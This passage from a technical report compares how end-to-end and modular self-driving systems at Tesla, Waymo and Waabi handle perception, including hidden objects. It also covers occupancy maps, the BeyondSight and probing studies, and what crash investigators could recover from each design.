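In a conventional ADS, engineers train the detector to match hand-drawn boxes. If the box around a parked car is 30 cm too wide, training penalises the error equally whether the extra width is on the pavement side or the side where traffic passes. End-to-end training corrects the whole network according to the driving it produces, so an error on the traffic side matters more. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, describes the corrections as flowing "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", according to Teslarati's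 *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

### What the companies run

Early research systems kept the familiar stages inside one network. UniAD, from 2023, combined detection, tracking, prediction and planning. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that SparseDrive, a later system, represents each road user as a "query", a set of numbers that the network updates from frame to frame and passes on to prediction and planning. Engineers can decode a query into a box and a class, so these designs still have something close to a track.

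In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said that Tesla's driving network "no longer is doing explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries. The network takes in camera video and other data and outputs steering and acceleration. Engineers can prompt it to report objects or occupied space, but only the control outputs drive the car. Elluswamy (2026) described the same approach in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* in June 2026. By then Tesla had driverless taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas, and supplied driver-assistance software to 1.3 million vehicles.

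Waymo trains its system end to end too, but keeps an object list. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the network combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and "embeddings", sets of numbers that can carry details that a bounding box leaves out. A decoder uses both to predict how other road users will move and to generate the car's path, which a separate onboard layer then checks. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same arrangement.

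Vision-language-action models take images and written instructions and produce actions. Waymo's research model EMMA receives camera images, a command such as "turn left" and a text description of the car's recent movement, and it outputs points along a future path, according to Vanhoucke's slides in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. EMMA can also output objects. Its developers reported that it reasoned poorly about space and needed a lot of computing power, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's commercial cars use a vision-language model only for advice on unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes these models as too slow for real-time control.

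The labels applied to companies don't reliably reflect these differences. In June 2026, six months after Waymo described its end-to-end training, Elluswamy said that every other company seemed to use a modular approach. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Waabi, a developer of automated driving software, with Tesla and Wayve as companies whose networks turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. But Waabi has published a research planner with an intermediate stage that engineers can inspect.

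### Filled space without names

That stage is an occupancy map, which divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether something fills each one. Tesla adopted the idea in 2022. The website 42HOW (2022) lists the problems it was meant to solve, including objects missing from the training data, obstacles hanging above the road, and boxes with a fixed shape for each category.

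Occupancy maps handle several of this report's awkward shapes well. The box around a bus bent by 40° was about 8 metres wide, but the bus fills only about a third of it, and an occupancy map can mark the rest as free. It can also show a pickup towed at an angle without classifying the pickup and the tow truck as one object or two. A pedestrian beside a parked car fills separate cells, so the two can't be merged into one box with a false speed.

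A plain occupancy map has no object identities or velocities, which is why the Cruise car braked so late for "occupied space". A network can predict future occupancy or estimate a speed for each cell, which solves much of the problem for visible objects. Once a van hides a child, however, the network has to keep some record that the space behind the van may not be empty.

Waabi's planner, QuAD, first generates candidate paths and then estimates occupancy only at the places and times those paths need. This can save a lot of computing, since a full map of a 100-metre square with half-metre cells has 40,000 cells for each future moment. However, the car never produces a complete map of estimated occupancy, so an investigator would have to run the model again to get an estimate for any other place or time.

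Tesla's evidence for occupancy is mostly about braking. In an August 2022 post quoted by Teslarati, Elluswamy wrote that Autopilot was preventing about 40 crashes a day in which drivers had floored the accelerator instead of the brake. Preventing these crashes requires detecting that something is in front of the car, which is easier than predicting where a hidden pedestrian will reappear.

### What a hand-off loses and what it reveals

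Elluswamy's first argument against separate modules is that human preferences are very hard to write in code. Engineers would have to specify, for example, when driving through a puddle is worse than briefly using an empty oncoming lane. He adds that the connection between perception and planning can lose critical information, as Uber's history rule did in Tempe. An end-to-end network has no such rule, but it could learn to give too little weight to past movement.

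He also shows a clip in which the car ahead starts to spin towards a barrier. The Tesla brakes at roughly 4 m/s² before the other car hits the barrier and bounces back into its lane. At constant velocity, the other car would have left the lane, so the clip suggests that the network predicted more than simple motion. Cruise's software did not make this kind of prediction when the Nissan was about to hit the pedestrian. But companies choose which clips to show, and a failure rate can't be estimated from one success.

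Waymo objects that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches a decision. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that such systems could not meet the company's safety standards at its scale of operation. He gave no test results, and Axios points out that strict standards would favour the company with the longest record.

Waymo uses a validation layer to check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The company calls this layer independent, but it wrote in 2025 that the explicit objects inside the main model make validation possible during driving. The layer and the main model may therefore share an object list. If the sensor-fusion stage has dropped a pedestrian, a validation layer that relies on the same list could approve a path through that person.

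Crash statistics can't settle the argument either. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard prepared for European regulators, reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile with its supervised system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather or time of day. The figures also reflect human supervision of the system. Waymo's good record reflects its lidar, radar, maps and choice of cities as well as its object list.

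### Whether hidden objects stay in memory

Papais and colleagues tested directly whether an end-to-end network keeps track of road users that its sensors can no longer detect. They extended the nuScenes dataset, whose standard labels leave out objects with no lidar or radar points. They estimated each hidden object's position from its movement before it disappeared and, where possible, after it reappeared. This raised the number of labelled boxes from 932,000 to 1.33 million, so about 30% of the boxes now mark hidden objects.

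They then modified SparseDrive in three steps that resemble the prediction and correction of a Kalman filter:

1. The network moves each query forward using past motion alone, without the new camera images.
2. It updates the queries from the new images.
3. For each object, it keeps whichever version has the higher confidence, then refines it.

The first step prevents an empty image from erasing an object. The table gives the mean average precision for hidden and visible objects, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

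| Network | Hidden objects in training labels | Score, hidden | Score, visible | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | No | 0 | 0.415 | 0.61 m |
| With steps 1 and 3 added | No | 0 | 0.413 | 0.61 m |
| SparseDrive | Yes | 0.021 | 0.403 | 0.61 m |
| With step 1 added | Yes | 0.126 | 0.406 | 0.58 m |
| Full BeyondSight | Yes | 0.249 | 0.421 | 0.54 m |

Adding a memory mechanism did not help when the labels treated hidden objects as absent, and better labels helped little without the mechanism. Training on the standard labels therefore teaches a network to stop reporting a pedestrian who walks behind a van, and the standard evaluation counts a correct guess about that pedestrian as a false alarm.

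Even the best score is low, and the benefit for driving is uncertain. On 600 samples in which a hidden road user came near the car's planned path, the collision rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08. If these figures are percentages, as in the paper's main comparison, the difference is less than one collision across all 600 samples. The researchers also compared planned paths with recordings and never let the network drive. In the study of seven methods described earlier, this kind of test predicted driving performance poorly.

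The benchmark covers only fairly smooth motion, so it leaves out pedestrians who stop or turn while hidden. Papais and colleagues warn that remembered objects can drift from their true positions during long gaps. nuScenes recordings last about 20 seconds, too short to reproduce the 25 seconds that the cat Kit Kat spent under a Waymo car.

A longer video history might help. To illustrate the size of Tesla's task, Elluswamy gives an example, which he says is not the exact configuration, of a network that takes in 30 seconds of video from seven cameras. The network has to reduce about two billion units of input to two outputs, steering and acceleration. Twenty-five seconds after an animal walked under the car, a network with that much history would still have the images, but it would also have to learn that they matter.

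### Whether a represented object affects the driving

A score of zero for hidden objects covers only the network's output. A trace of the pedestrian could remain in its internal numbers and still influence the steering. Researchers look for such traces with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact, such as a vehicle's future position, from those numbers.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probes three models trained on Waymo's public data. One imitates recorded drivers, another learns by trial and error in a simulator, and the third, SMART, predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. The probes generally predicted other vehicles' positions one to four seconds ahead better from the models' internal states than from the raw input. The models had therefore computed information about future movement that was not explicit in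 the input.

In the first two models, however, the signal for the vehicle about to be hit became strong only in the last second before a collision. A car at 15 m/s covers 15 metres in that time but needs 16 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s². Both models also drove worse when the researchers removed all other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. They seem to have used surrounding traffic partly as a cue for where the road goes.

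To test whether the predictions affected the plan, Jeon and colleagues changed them inside the network. Each vehicle's internal state is a set of 128 numbers, g. The probe supplies a direction w for each forecast time, which points towards a chosen future position. The altered state is

g′ = g + (α ÷ S) · Σ w

where S is the number of forecast times, the sum runs over all of them, and α sets the strength of the change. In some scenes the change put the other vehicle in the car's path, and in others it corrected a wrong prediction. A second probe then read the car's own plan from a later layer.

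When the researchers altered the prediction about other vehicles, the plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for SMART. Information about other vehicles therefore influences these models' plans, but in almost four cases in ten the plan stayed the same. The researchers tested correcting a mistake in only 5 to 16 cases per model.

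These experiments study a stage after the one where the errors in this report occur. The models received vehicle positions rather than camera images, so another program had already separated and tracked the objects. The probes also divided the road into squares 12.5 metres wide, which is too coarse to distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car beside them. Because a probe read the plan, the study doesn't show that a car would have braked.

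The same caution applies to the driver's display. According to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, version 15 of Tesla's driver-assistance software generates a moving picture of the surrounding street, whereas an earlier parking display drew outlines of objects. A pedestrian in that picture shows that the software can depict pedestrians, but it doesn't establish whether they affect the steering.

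### Other robots

A robot's hand often hides the object it is reaching for. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) evaluates vision-language-action models when something blocks the view, and tries to improve them by having them predict what another viewpoint would show. *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) addresses objects outside the camera's view. A robot at a table can usually pause or look again, so a method that works there may be too slow for a car. Elluswamy says that Tesla's driving technology transfers to its humanoid robot, Optimus, but his examples are generated videos of the robot walking through a factory, which don't test whether it remembers hidden objects.

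### What an investigator could recover

After the Tempe crash, investigators could read the pedestrian's changing classification and predicted path in the log, and Uber could identify the rule that discarded her tracking history. A network without explicit tracks would not have those log entries or that rule in the same form.

| Question after a crash | Modular system | End-to-end system without required objects |
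|---|---|---|
| Did the software have a record of the pedestrian? | Read the stored track | Read any stored object outputs, or rerun the network and prompt it for objects |
| Did it use her earlier movement? | Check the log and the prediction rules | Change the earlier frames and see whether the driving output changes |
| Why did the car not brake? | Compare the track, prediction, plan and braking rules | Alter the scene or the internal state; several causes may be inseparable |
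| Would a new version have braked? | Replay the recording | Replay the recording, though retraining may have changed other behaviour too |

Elluswamy argues that the optional outputs make Tesla's network traceable. If a car parks too close to another, for example, engineers can check whether the network's three-dimensional reconstruction was wrong. This helps them find faults, but a correct reconstruction would not prove that the steering depended on it. A stronger test is to remove a pedestrian from the recorded video and run the network again. If the planned braking stays the same, the pedestrian had little influence on it, whatever the object output shows. Tesla already replays old failures with new software, and its simulator can alter recorded scenes in this way.

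To rerun the network, an outside investigator would need its exact version, the company's tools and a recording that starts early enough. If a pedestrian disappeared behind a van three seconds before impact and the recording covers only the last two, the rerun starts with no information about the pedestrian and can't show whether the original network had retained any.

Waymo's design should leave more to inspect, because its cars could store both the object list and the validation layer's decisions. However, if a pedestrian is missing from the list, the decoder may still have received some information about them through the embeddings.

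A modular design does not guarantee a useful record. Ford's module in Philadelphia stored data only on the vehicle selected as the one ahead, and the module in San Antonio stored nothing about the crash. California's DMV can request footage with "target tracking representations", but an end-to-end car would have no such representations from the time of the crash unless it had produced and saved object outputs while driving.

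Saving the object lists would take little space. A list of 100 objects with ten 4-byte numbers each, updated ten times a second, comes to 1.2 megabytes for 30 seconds. Producing the list takes computing power that a car may need for driving, but a regulator could require the list without requiring the car to use it to drive.
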